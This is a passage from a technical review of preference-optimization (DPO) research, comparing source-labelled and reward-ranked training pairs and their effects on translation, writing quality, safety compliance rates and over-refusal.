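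Labels based on authorship can thus become less reliable as models improve. A dataset that always marked the human translation as chosen would have become less reliable within two years, at least when the rejected translations came from the best systems.

Automatic scores had already suggested this problem. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) used two scoring models to compare human translations with those of GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. For translations into English, GPT-4 scored higher than the human reference in 79% of cases with one scorer and 54% with the other. For translations out of English, the figures were 49% and 38%. In one example, the human translator left the abbreviation "CEP" unexplained, while GPT-4 explained that it meant Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council.

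Xu and colleagues used the scores to build preference pairs, marking the best of the three translations of each sentence as chosen and the worst as rejected, whoever had written them. Bilingual raters scored ALMA's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences before and after training. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6, so labels from an automatic scorer led to an improvement that people could see. The training method also mattered. Xu and colleagues dropped DPO's reference model and added an SFT term for the chosen translation, whereas ordinary DPO on the same pairs slightly lowered ALMA's automatic scores.

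A scorer can also be too narrow. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) ranked translations by the share of source words that had a counterpart in the translation. This measure detects omissions, but it would also penalize a translator who sensibly condensed a sentence. Most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT, and many human ones were rejected. Training on these pairs reduced omissions and invented content, but results on general measures of translation quality were mixed.

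### Weakening a good answer on purpose

BridgePO compares the higher-scoring document with a weaker rewrite of it, rather than comparing a human document with a model document. A model produces the rewrite, using plainer language, less depth, less emotion and more conventional ideas. The prompt asks it to keep the grammar correct, the information accurate and the main arguments intact. The rewrite serves as the rejected answer and should be competent but duller, so the trained model has to learn a finer distinction than the one between a critic's writing and a chatbot's.

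Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had earlier argued in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO works less well when the two answers in a pair are written separately, because they are then only weakly related. When one answer is a weakened copy of the other, the two are closely related, so more of the difference between them should be in quality.

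How much a model improves depends on the kind of damage in the rejected text. Xu and colleagues replaced their rejected translations with copies of the chosen ones in which they had randomly deleted and swapped words. For translations out of English, one automatic score was 82.7 before training, 83.1 after training with the scrambled copies, and 85.7 after training with the original rejected translations. A model can learn to avoid scrambled sentences without learning much about translation, especially if it rarely produced them to begin with.

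BridgePO's subtler damage still leaves cues. Qwen wrote both documents in most pairs, which largely removes the authorship confound, but in about a sixth of them the chosen document is human-written and the rejected one is a model's rewrite. Every rejected document also comes from the same rewriting prompt, so the model may learn the traces that prompt leaves. In the recital example, the weakened essay is 466 tokens long, compared with 593 for Qwen's original. It also breaks the instruction to preserve content by dropping the criticism of the pedalling and adding a mention of an ostinato, a repeated musical figure.

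BridgePO beat RubricPO by 1.1 points and its own variant v1 by 1.4. The second gap is surprisingly large, because v1 always pairs Qwen's document with a weakened copy, and if both methods used the same documents, more than three quarters of their pairs were the same. The researchers attribute the gap to the remaining pairs, in which BridgePO could start from a better human document. The study reports only one result per method, so chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

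A human evaluation confirmed that BridgePO's gains did not only reflect the preferences of model judges. Three annotators compared its answers with those of the strongest rival method on 120 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. By majority vote, BridgePO won 50% of the comparisons, lost 31% and tied 19%. It did best in role-playing, where it won 60%. The annotators did not compare H-MPO with the untrained model, so it is unknown whether human readers would also find that training on human documents made the model's writing worse.

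## Safety training with chosen and rejected answers from different sources

BridgeAlign's model scored a few points lower on tests of emotion and writing when answers were labelled by source. In safety training, the same kind of labelling was associated with much larger differences. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer other models' answers to its own, and it then complied with at least half of a set of harmful requests. When both answers in each pair were its own and a reward model had ranked them, it complied with 16%. They attribute the difference to superficial cues that distinguish the two sources. Labelling by source does seem to be at fault, but the reason may be that it often marked the less safe answer as chosen.

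### Seven ways to build a pair

The experiment used six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first had SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. It then had DPO training for three passes over 10,000 pairs, with β at 0.1. The 10,000 prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF and stayed the same, while the answers and the labelling method varied. "RM" stands for reward model.

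| Name | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC+Self | The dataset's chosen answer | The model's own | Source |
| GPT-4o+Self | GPT-4o's | The model's own | Source |
| Stronger+Self | A larger model's | The model's own | Source |
| Peer+RM | Best from the six models | Worst from the six models | Reward model |
| All+RM | Best from the six, four larger models and GPT-4o | Worst from the same pool | Reward model |
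| Original pairs | The dataset's chosen answer | The dataset's rejected answer | Annotators |
| Self+RM | The model's own best | The model's own worst | Reward model |

"HC" means "human-chosen", which is easy to misread as "human-written". The answers in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset came from small Alpaca models, which are Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a team of more than 28 annotators labelled them with help from AI (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). HC+Self therefore compares one small model's answer with another's, and neither was written by a person.

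For this dataset, Ji and colleagues collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, plus an overall preference that weighs one against the other. Wang and colleagues don't specify which they used, so a "chosen" answer could be the safer one, the more helpful one or the better one overall.

### Similar benchmark scores, different safety

To test general ability, the researchers built pairs in the same ways from 10,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a general dataset. They gave the models five standard tests of knowledge, common sense and resistance to falsehoods. Each model's average score varied by at most two percentage points between methods.

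Some individual scores changed more than the averages. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47% on MMLU after training on the original pairs, but 37% after training to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own. Its TruthfulQA score was higher with the GPT-4o pairs, at 50% compared with 39%. Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so a model's writing could change a great deal without affecting its score.

The safety test used the first 100 entries in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5, so lower is better.

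| Pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC+Self | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o+Self | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Stronger+Self | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Peer+RM | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| All+RM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
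| Original pairs | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Self+RM | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The three source-labelled methods had almost the same average, whether the chosen answers came from small Alpaca models, larger models or GPT-4o. The paper identifies stronger models' answers as the worst choice, but the Alpaca answers in HC+Self did no better. All three methods always used the model's own answer as the rejected one, without a judge comparing it with the chosen one.

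Using text from other models did not in itself harm safety. The All+RM pool included answers from GPT-4o and the larger models, and models trained on it complied much less often than those trained on GPT-4o+Self. The original pairs contained none of the trained model's own writing, yet they also produced safer models than HC+Self, in which half the answers were the model's own. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that safety depends on how closely the preference data resembles the model's own output. However, the models had already undergone SFT on 50,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples, which should have made them more likely to generate that dataset's answers.

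Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models complied with the requests before DPO. If a model already complied with about half of them after SFT, training on the source-labelled pairs did little to improve its safety, but if it complied with far fewer, the training made it less safe.

The paper also reports a cruder measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. By this measure, Mistral-7B-v0.1 failed on 90% of requests after training on the original pairs, but GPT-4o gave only 4% of its answers the highest harm rating. Many of the answers without a refusal phrase must therefore have received a lower harm rating. They may have redirected the user or been too vague or confused to be useful.

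All+RM had the lowest or joint lowest failure rate on this cruder measure for all six models, even though Self+RM had the lowest rate of harmful compliance. Perhaps the models in the larger pool often used stock refusals, and training taught these phrases more reliably than it taught models to avoid harmful compliance.

### Signs of a shortcut

The first evidence for a shortcut is the training loss. When Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o+Self pairs, the loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps and stayed there. With Self+RM pairs, it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A pair has less influence on training as its margin grows, so most of the three passes over the GPT-4o pairs probably had little effect on the model, regardless of what those pairs could have taught it about safety.

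The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On GPT-4o+Self pairs, it scored nearly all the chosen answers close to 1 and nearly all the rejected ones close to 0. This is unsurprising, because classifiers can usually identify which of two models wrote an answer. On Self+RM pairs, the scores overlapped.

Chosen and rejected answers can be highly separable even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut. In an ideal safety dataset, every chosen answer might decline a harmful request and every rejected answer might comply with it. A linear classifier could easily separate those answers, and the DPO loss would also fall quickly. The GPT-4o pairs are suspicious because the trained models still complied with so many harmful requests.

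Wang and colleagues plotted harmful compliance against the classifier's loss for all six models and found a curved relationship. Models were least safe when the classifier separated the answers almost perfectly, and safest when it separated them moderately well. According to the paper, very separable pairs let a model rely on style, while pairs that are hard to separate may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels.

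But the datasets on the plot also differ in how their answers were chosen and labelled. The highly separable datasets were largely the source-labelled ones, so the curve partly repeats the comparison in the table. A cleaner test would vary separability while keeping the answer sources and the labelling method fixed.

Independent evidence indicates that the two answers in a pair can be too similar. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. Training against the rejected refusal made the chosen one less probable too, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied. In a one-word version of the experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never"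 could sharply increase the probability of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues then removed the pairs whose answers were most similar in the model's internal representation, which largely prevented the model from becoming less safe. This worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss function. Their measure of similarity differs from linear separability, but their experiment shows the effect of changing the training pairs, which the plot in *More is Less* could not show.

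A model can also have good training metrics and still behave unsafely when the same model wrote both answers. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters to prefer its own refusals to its own harmful answers. It learned to rank nearly all the training pairs correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. Two attempts with pairs from other sources also failed to make the models safer, but SFT on refusals succeeded.

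Menezes and colleagues point out that the DPO figures compare two given answers and don't show which answer the model would write on its own. The Portuguese model and its test were small, and a margin of about 1 leaves a loss well above zero. Even so, the mismatch between training figures and behaviour in *More is Less* could have happened without any source cue.

### Controls for length, format and relevance

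Wang and colleagues looked for the cue by removing three candidates from the HC+Self pairs, one at a time. The starting rate of 0.51 matches the Llama-2-7B result.

| Change to the HC+Self pairs | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Match the average length of chosen and rejected answers | 0.49 |
| Remove stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols | 0.60 |
| Keep only pairs whose answers GPT-4 rated equally relevant | 0.53 |

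Length was a plausible cue because the models' own answers to the safety prompts were much longer than the dataset's, so a model could have reduced its loss just by learning to write less. On the general prompts, the models' answers were shorter than the dataset's. The models' own answers also contained stray formatting, such as labels for the user and the assistant, which would have been an easy cue to learn.

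None of the changes made the model clearly safer. With 100 requests, even the rise to 0.60 could be due to chance. The results make it unlikely that any of these three features was the main cause. They don't rule out source cues in general, because word choice and content also identify an author, and each altered dataset still contained the other two cues. The researchers don't report rerunning the classifier on the altered pairs, so it is unclear how much harder the answers had become to tell apart.

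The controls also left the labels unchanged. If the model's own answer was safer than the chosen one, matching their lengths would not have corrected the label. Wrong labels could therefore explain why all three controls failed, but so could a cue that nobody has identified.

### The same chosen answers with different rejected ones

HC+Self and the original pairs provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They share the same prompts and chosen answers and differ only in the rejected answer, which comes from the model being trained in HC+Self and from the dataset in the original pairs. The original pairs produced the safer model all six times, by 27 to 37 percentage points, with an average of 31.

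Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large. A rate near 50%, measured on 100 requests, has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the smallest of the six gaps is about four times its standard error. Smaller differences are less certain, such as the 8 points between HC+Self and GPT-4o+Self for Llama-3.1-8B and the 3 points between All+RM and Self+RM for Qwen2-7B.

The six results are not fully independent, because every model trained on the same prompts and answered the same 100 requests. The comparison also depends on GPT-4o's judgement, though five of the six models did better with the original pairs on the cruder refusal measure too. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which used stock refusals more often after training on HC+Self.

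The chosen answers were identical, so their quality or probability alone cannot explain the gap, and the rejected answers must have changed what the model learned. According to the source-cue reading, using the model's own answers as the rejected ones made authorship predict which answer was chosen. In the original pairs, similar Alpaca models wrote both answers, so style predicted the choice much less well. But replacing the rejected answers also removed the annotators' comparison, because they had compared the dataset's two answers with each other, not the chosen answer with the new model's.

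### The model's own answer may have been safer

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers in 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. It labeled 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe. They explain that "chosen" in this dataset means only the safer of two answers, and both may be harmful.

An unsafe chosen answer can still teach safety if the rejected one is worse. But if the rejected answer is replaced with the model's own, the chosen answer can become the less safe of the two. Suppose 82% of chosen answers are unsafe and half of the model's own answers are safe (an invented figure), whether or not the chosen answer is safe. Then 41% of pairs would train the model to prefer an unsafe answer to a safe one, and only 9% would do the opposite. In the remaining half, both answers would be safe or both unsafe. The same chosen answers could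 therefore be useful in one dataset and harmful in another.

Whether this happened depends on how safe the models were after SFT. The 50,000 safety examples used for SFT came from the same dataset, but Wang and colleagues don't specify which answers the models were trained on. If those answers were also mostly unsafe, the models may have learned to comply with harmful requests, and it would often have been right to reject their own answers.

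Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o+Self. GPT-4o normally declines seriously harmful requests, so its answers should seldom have been less safe than those of a 7-billion-parameter model. Yet models trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers complied with 54% of the test requests on average. When both answers in a pair were safe, the model would have learned little about safety from them and could have learned mostly about differences in style.

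The prompts are another possible explanation. Ji and colleagues asked for prompts at three levels of severity, from minor to severe harm. GPT-4o may have answered many of the milder ones in helpful detail, and a model could have learned from those answers to be more forthcoming with every request. The human-written refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report* made a model refuse too often, whereas the GPT-4o pairs left models refusing too rarely, which suggests that GPT-4o's answers were not consistently refusals.

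Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older safety dataset from Anthropic, and Self+RM again gave the safest models. But HH-RLHF has label problems too. Kumar and colleagues found that 87.2% of the rejected answers in its single-turn conversations were safe, and concluded that answers were often rejected for being unhelpful. That figure may not apply to Wang and colleagues' pairs, because they used only the harmlessness part of the dataset. Still, the second experiment doesn't settle whether the pattern came from the labels or from who wrote the answers.

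### How much the ranking contributed

Self+RM also had an advantage unrelated to authorship. For each prompt, the reward model chose the best and worst of several answers, so the difference in safety within a pair was probably larger and more consistent than in pairs labelled by source. The original pairs had human and AI annotation, but their answers had already been sampled by somebody else. Comparing Self+RM with either the source-labelled or the original pairs therefore changes both the author and the selection process.

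Wang and colleagues define a variant that pools only the model's own answer and GPT-4o's, and uses a reward model to decide which to mark as chosen. They define a similar variant for larger models, but their full table of safety results includes neither. If training on these ranked pairs produced models as safe as Self+RM does, the source of the text would matter much less than the labels.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) partly tests how much selection matters. It uses 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts to compare the dataset's own pairs with pairs sampled from the model being trained. For the sampled pairs, the model wrote 50 answers to each prompt, and two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, selected the pair. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to AdvBench requests, averaged over three training runs. The threshold for "harmful"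 was lower than in *More is Less*.

| Model | Dataset's pairs | Model's own answers, ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The Alpaca result is the most informative because Alpaca-7B had also written the answers in the dataset. The newly sampled answers therefore came from nearly the same model, yet the harmful share fell by 8 points, probably because of better selection. The Mistral result also shows that the original pairs can teach safety well even though many of the chosen answers are unsafe, since that model had no explicit safety training beforehand.

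None of these conditions paired the dataset's chosen answers with the model's own, so the experiment cannot explain why HC+Self did so badly. It does make Self+RM's lead over the original pairs weaker evidence that models learn safety best from their own writing. The advantage may also be short-lived. After Zhang and colleagues trained the models further on 10,000 ordinary instructions, Alpaca's share of harmful answers rose to 86.8% if it had first trained on the dataset's pairs and to 84.4% if it had trained on its own.

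Researchers could test HC+Self directly by having a safety judge score both answers in every pair and training only on pairs where the model's own answer was clearly less safe. Authorship would still predict every label. If the model was about as safe as one trained on the original pairs, wrong labels would explain most of the 31-point gap. If it still complied with half the requests, source cues would be a much stronger explanation.

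## Human-written refusals and other answers the model would rarely produce

Bilibili, a Chinese video company, trained its small chat model Index-1.9B-Chat to prefer human-written refusals to the model's usual responses to unsafe requests. This made the model refuse too often and forget earlier skills, but training it on refusals it had written itself did not. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation for these side effects. The *Index SLM Technical Report* attributes them to the human text being improbable for the model, as the improbable-text reading would predict. Other experiments suggest that such text can waste training or cause side effects, but also that models often learn well from it if it is good.

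### Two kinds of refusal

Bilibili took the human-written refusals from a curated collection and generated others by giving the model a system prompt that told it to refuse. It used the model's own refusals to train the released model. The safety pairs were part of a set of more than 100,000 pairs that also covered writing and instruction following. Bilibili ran DPO for one pass over the data, with β set to 0.1.

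The report gives no refusal rates or perplexities for either scheme, so the size of the difference is unknown. Bilibili's in-house test of over 300 prompts has no safety category. On that test, DPO with the self-written refusals raised the writing score from 2.47 to 2.59 out of 3 and lowered the knowledge score from 2.22 to 2.12. The report gives no matching scores for the human refusals.

In one example, both answers refuse to explain how to create a harmful computer virus, but they differ in much else. The human-written refusal apologizes, says it cannot answer "for now" and invites another question. The model's own refusal explains that viruses damage systems and steal information, notes that spreading one is illegal, and suggests antivirus software and regular backups.

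The human refusal never mentions viruses and would fit any request. A model that learns to prefer it after unsafe prompts could easily start using it after harmless ones, even if the model was already likely to write it. The refusal is also less helpful. The problem may therefore have been that the human refusals were generic or poor, not that the model was unlikely to write them.

The model's own refusal was not strictly on-policy either, because the model needed a special instruction to produce it. Without that instruction, it would presumably have complied with many of the requests. But once such a refusal has begun, the model assigns high probability to the rest of the words, so training mainly has to change the opening, whereas with a human refusal it may have to change the wording throughout.

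### How training moves improbable text

A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step that makes one token more probable raises that token's score and lowers the others, with the largest reductions for the tokens that were most probable. A step that makes a token less probable lowers its score and raises the others, with the largest increases for the other tokens that were most probable.

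Suppose only four tokens could come next. The table gives their probabilities after one deliberately large step, applied directly to the scores.

| Token | Before | After raising D | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 49.8% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 33.6% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 12.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| D | 1% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Raising D resembles training on an improbable chosen answer. D becomes four times as probable, so its log-probability rises by 1.4. The same step applied to A would raise A's by only 0.2. DPO measures changes in log-probability, so an improbable chosen answer can build up a margin quickly while remaining improbable. If the novelist's passage in the harbour example went from a log-probability of −600 to −556, its implicit reward would be 4.4 at β = 0.1. That alone would cut the pair's weight from 50% to about 1.2%,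 though the model would still almost never write the passage.

Lowering D's probability resembles training against a rejected answer that is already improbable. D started with almost no probability, so most of the eight points A gained came from B and C. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and reports that it is stronger when the rejected text is less probable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes probability draining from every response except the most probable one.

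When the rejected answer is the model's own, training starts in the case described in the last column. The rejected text is probable, so lowering its probability frees probability for many alternatives. Squeezing can begin once training has made the rejected answer improbable. DPO's weight limits this because it shrinks as the margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that the weight often does not shrink enough, so "easy" rejected answers can still cause large, noisy updates to the model.

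The table treats the two pushes separately, which is accurate once the chosen and rejected answers have diverged. Where they still share the same preceding text, the side effects on the scores of other tokens cancel. A real model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step on one answer can change unrelated answers. Learning the wording of an improbable answer requires larger changes to the model, which could plausibly have caused the forgetting that Bilibili saw.

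The loss does not act directly on text that appears in neither answer. Pan and colleagues emphasize that if the dataset doesn't cover a kind of very good answer, DPO has no explicit signal to make it more probable. Text in neither answer can still gain or lose probability indirectly. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the upward push on chosen answers from the downward push on rejected ones. The downward push had no clear effect on in-distribution targets but affected out-of-distribution ones later in training.

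These indirect effects can help for a while. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes QRPO, a relative of DPO that learns from single scored answers instead of pairs. With a very small β, QRPO lowered the probability of most training answers, but the model improved because some of that probability moved to even better answers. Training later degraded sharply, which the researchers attribute to uncontrolled changes building up. They warn that testing on a single task can miss damage to other abilities.

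As a remedy, they suggest training in several rounds with a larger β and collecting fresh answers from the model between rounds. If the reward stays the same, N rounds at β have the same ideal result as one round at β/N, but each round changes the model less. This equivalence doesn't hold for source-labelled pairs with fresh rejected answers, as in SPIN, because the implied reward compares human text with the current model's text and so changes whenever the model does.

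### Does the gradient vanish?

In the strongest version of the improbable-text reading, *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that DPO cannot learn from off-policy chosen answers at all. The claim is about models that answer questions about images, which often hallucinate, or describe things that are not in the picture. Developers try to correct this by having people or stronger models revise the answers, then training on pairs of revised and original answers.

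Zhang and colleagues start from the chosen answer's implicit reward, β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)]. If the reference model gives the answer almost no probability, the denominator approaches zero. They conclude that the reward goes to infinity, the weight σ(−margin) goes to zero, and the pair has no effect on training.

The weight also depends on the numerator, the answer's probability under the trained model. The trained and reference models are identical at the start, so the ratio is exactly one, the implicit reward is zero, and the weight is one half, whether the answer's log-probability is −6 or −600. The reward can become large, and the weight vanish, only after training has made the answer much more probable, so a vanishing weight cannot prevent the first steps. Those steps are, if anything, larger for improbable tokens, as the example with token D showed.

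Zhang and colleagues also base an argument on the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which becomes infinite if the trained model writes something the reference model gives zero probability. But language models almost never give a text a probability of exactly zero. If the trained model wrote the novelist's passage once in every thousand answers, the passage would add about 0.6 to the measure of drift, or 0.06 to the penalty when β is 0.1. The penalty would be much larger if the model wrote that exact passage every time, but developers hope it will instead write other passages with similar qualities.

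Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, give a more careful version of this argument. They recognize that the weight is one half before the first update. They argue that after that update, the improbable answer's reward tends to be so large that the weight falls to nearly zero, even though the model is still very unlikely to produce the answer. The mechanism is sound, but at ordinary learning rates it takes more than one step. The Inkling run on Gutenberg pairs took more than a hundred steps to reach its full margin.

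The P²-DPO paper's results are also evidence against a vanishing gradient. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that handles images and text, on pairs with human corrections and compared this training with their own method, in which the model wrote both answers.

| Training | POPE, F1 score | HallusionBench, accuracy | AMBER, hallucination rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
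| None | 85.1 | 48.2% | 36.4% |
| DPO on human-corrected pairs | 86.4 | 51.3% | 34.5% |
| P²-DPO on the model's own pairs | 87.4 | 55.6% | 26.7% |

Human corrections improved all three results, so those pairs must have had some effect on training. The model's own answers did better still, but Zhang and colleagues also added a second loss and a weighting scheme. They produced the better answer by showing the model an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image, or by amplifying the difference between its predictions for clear and noisy versions of the image.

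The second loss seems to matter a great deal. In a separate ablation, removing it raised the hallucination rate from 29.3% to 33.1%, even though the model still wrote all its own training answers. The rate for human-corrected pairs was only slightly higher, at 34.5%. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the human-corrected pairs did slightly better on HallusionBench, at 59.1% compared with 58.6%. So the experiment supports using pairs that target visual mistakes but gives only weak evidence about who should write them.

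In a more revealing test, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V correct the model's answers with as few edits as possible. Before DPO, they used SFT to make both the corrected answers and the dataset's reference answers more probable, and used the resulting model as the reference model. The original model's answers were still the rejected ones. This procedure is close to what the original DPO paper advises, applied to expert corrections.

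With 4,800 training examples, their method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER by 13.26% compared with the previous best method, which had used 16,000. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, adding the SFT stage also gave much better results than DPO alone. SFT made the chosen answers more probable but left in the cues to who wrote them, so this result favours the view that DPO struggles because the chosen text is improbable over the view that it struggles because the model learns those cues. But the SFT stage also gave the model extra training on good answers, which could by itself explain the improvement.

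### When the model's own answers are the worse choice

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a model learns best from pairs it has written itself depends on the model. The study compared pairs the current model had just written with pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers came from a range of other models. Both sets used the same prompts and were labelled by PairRM, a small model that compares answers, so authorship did not decide which answer was chosen. The result suggests that improbable text is not the main obstacle, since a model's own pairs should then usually work best.

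The researchers trained each model for two rounds, using every combination of the two kinds of pair. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's, corrected for length.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
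| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback twice | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own answers twice | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama, which had already been through preference training, gained most from its own answers. Phi-2, the smallest and weakest of the three, got slightly worse in the first round when it trained on its own answers. Zephyr did better with other models' answers at first, and its own answers worked better only after a round on UltraFeedback. Two other weak models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, also did better with UltraFeedback in every comparison, though the first round lowered Pythia's score with either kind of pair.

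Sun and colleagues explain this as two stages of training. In the "preference injection" stage, the model is weak, cannot yet produce answers worth choosing, and benefits from diverse examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model can already write good answers, and the quality of the examples matters more.

To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of the text's origin, they trained Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written both answers. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but, like its own pairs, had little diversity. The Llama answers were also better than UltraFeedback's, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random one to UltraFeedback's chosen answer 58.8% of the time, after correction for length.

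| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Score after first round (start: 8.1) | Score after second round, following UltraFeedback (start: 20.8) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama's answers | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| Zephyr's own answers | 13.7 | 33.3 |

In the first round, Llama's answers worked about as well as Zephyr's own, so being off-policy made almost no difference when diversity was low. In the second round, Llama's better answers raised the score more than UltraFeedback's did. Both results are evidence against the idea that off-policy text is harmful in itself.

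In the second round, training on Zephyr's own answers still led to a score four points higher than training on Llama's, and answer quality may not explain the gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 24.6 on the same benchmark before training, compared with 20.8 for Zephyr at that stage, so its answers were probably at least as good. The remaining advantage could come from training on-policy. But the advantage depends on correcting for length, since Llama's pairs did marginally better without the correction, at 37.0 compared with 36.9.

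Sun and colleagues also define "diversity" narrowly, as the difference in log-probability between the two answers in a pair. Different models usually wrote the two answers in an UltraFeedback pair, whereas a single model wrote both answers in each of the other sets. The first round may therefore have helped because it compared answers from different models.

A weak model could learn from such comparisons which models' habits the judge prefers, as well as what makes an answer good. Zephyr's answers more than doubled in average length after one round of training on UltraFeedback, but became only about 55% longer after training on its own pairs. The benchmark corrects for length but not for all other habits. Cues about which model wrote an answer could have contributed to the improvement, here by moving a weak model towards the style of stronger ones.

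Sun and colleagues propose a test for deciding which pairs to use. The current model answers a sample of prompts, and the preference model compares its answers with the dataset's. If the dataset's answers win more often, the developer trains on those, and otherwise on the model's own. Before training, Llama's own answers won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%, and following the rule led to the better data in each case. With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO.

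The rule failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers. Zephyr's answers won 58% of comparisons, but a second round on UltraFeedback still helped more than one on its own answers. The rule also inherits the preference model's biases. Even so, it tests whether the outside answers are better, while a developer who labels by source assumes they are.

### The quality of the chosen answer

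Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers raises scores more than making the rejected answers worse does. But improving the chosen answers usually also widens the quality gap within a pair. To separate the two effects, they used reward-model scores to build sets of UltraFeedback pairs with different gaps and levels of chosen quality.

When both sets had a large gap between chosen and rejected answers, better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. When both had a small gap, they raised it from 21.3 to 28.4. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. A developer would therefore gain little from making the rejected answers worse and much more from finding better chosen ones, even if they come from another author.

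The model's own answers can still be useful as rejected answers. Pan and colleagues replaced part of their data with pairs whose rejected answers the model had written. When the chosen answers were good, a 10% share of such pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2. When the chosen answers were poor, the same shares raised the score from 25.8 to only 27.7 and 27.4. Mathematics scores rose slightly in all four cases, but the truthfulness score fell by about two points when the chosen answers were good.

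Forgetting also depended on the data in their experiments. Before DPO, the model scored 74.3 on the instruction-following test IFEval. After training on pairs built from the Open Assistant 2 prompts, it scored between 66.5 and 72.7, with the lowest score for the lowest-quality chosen answers. On UltraFeedback prompts, most mixtures raised the score, to as much as 77.4, and the lowest score was 72.3, again with the lowest-quality chosen answers. Human refusals that fit any question might likewise have caused less forgetting if they had been better.

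Matrenok and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy data across several training methods, including DPO and QRPO. They use "off-policy" for answers sampled from the reference model, which are on-policy at the start of training as this report uses the term, and "offline" for a dataset's existing answers. They also tried running SFT on the chosen answers first. A reward model scored or ranked the answers throughout.

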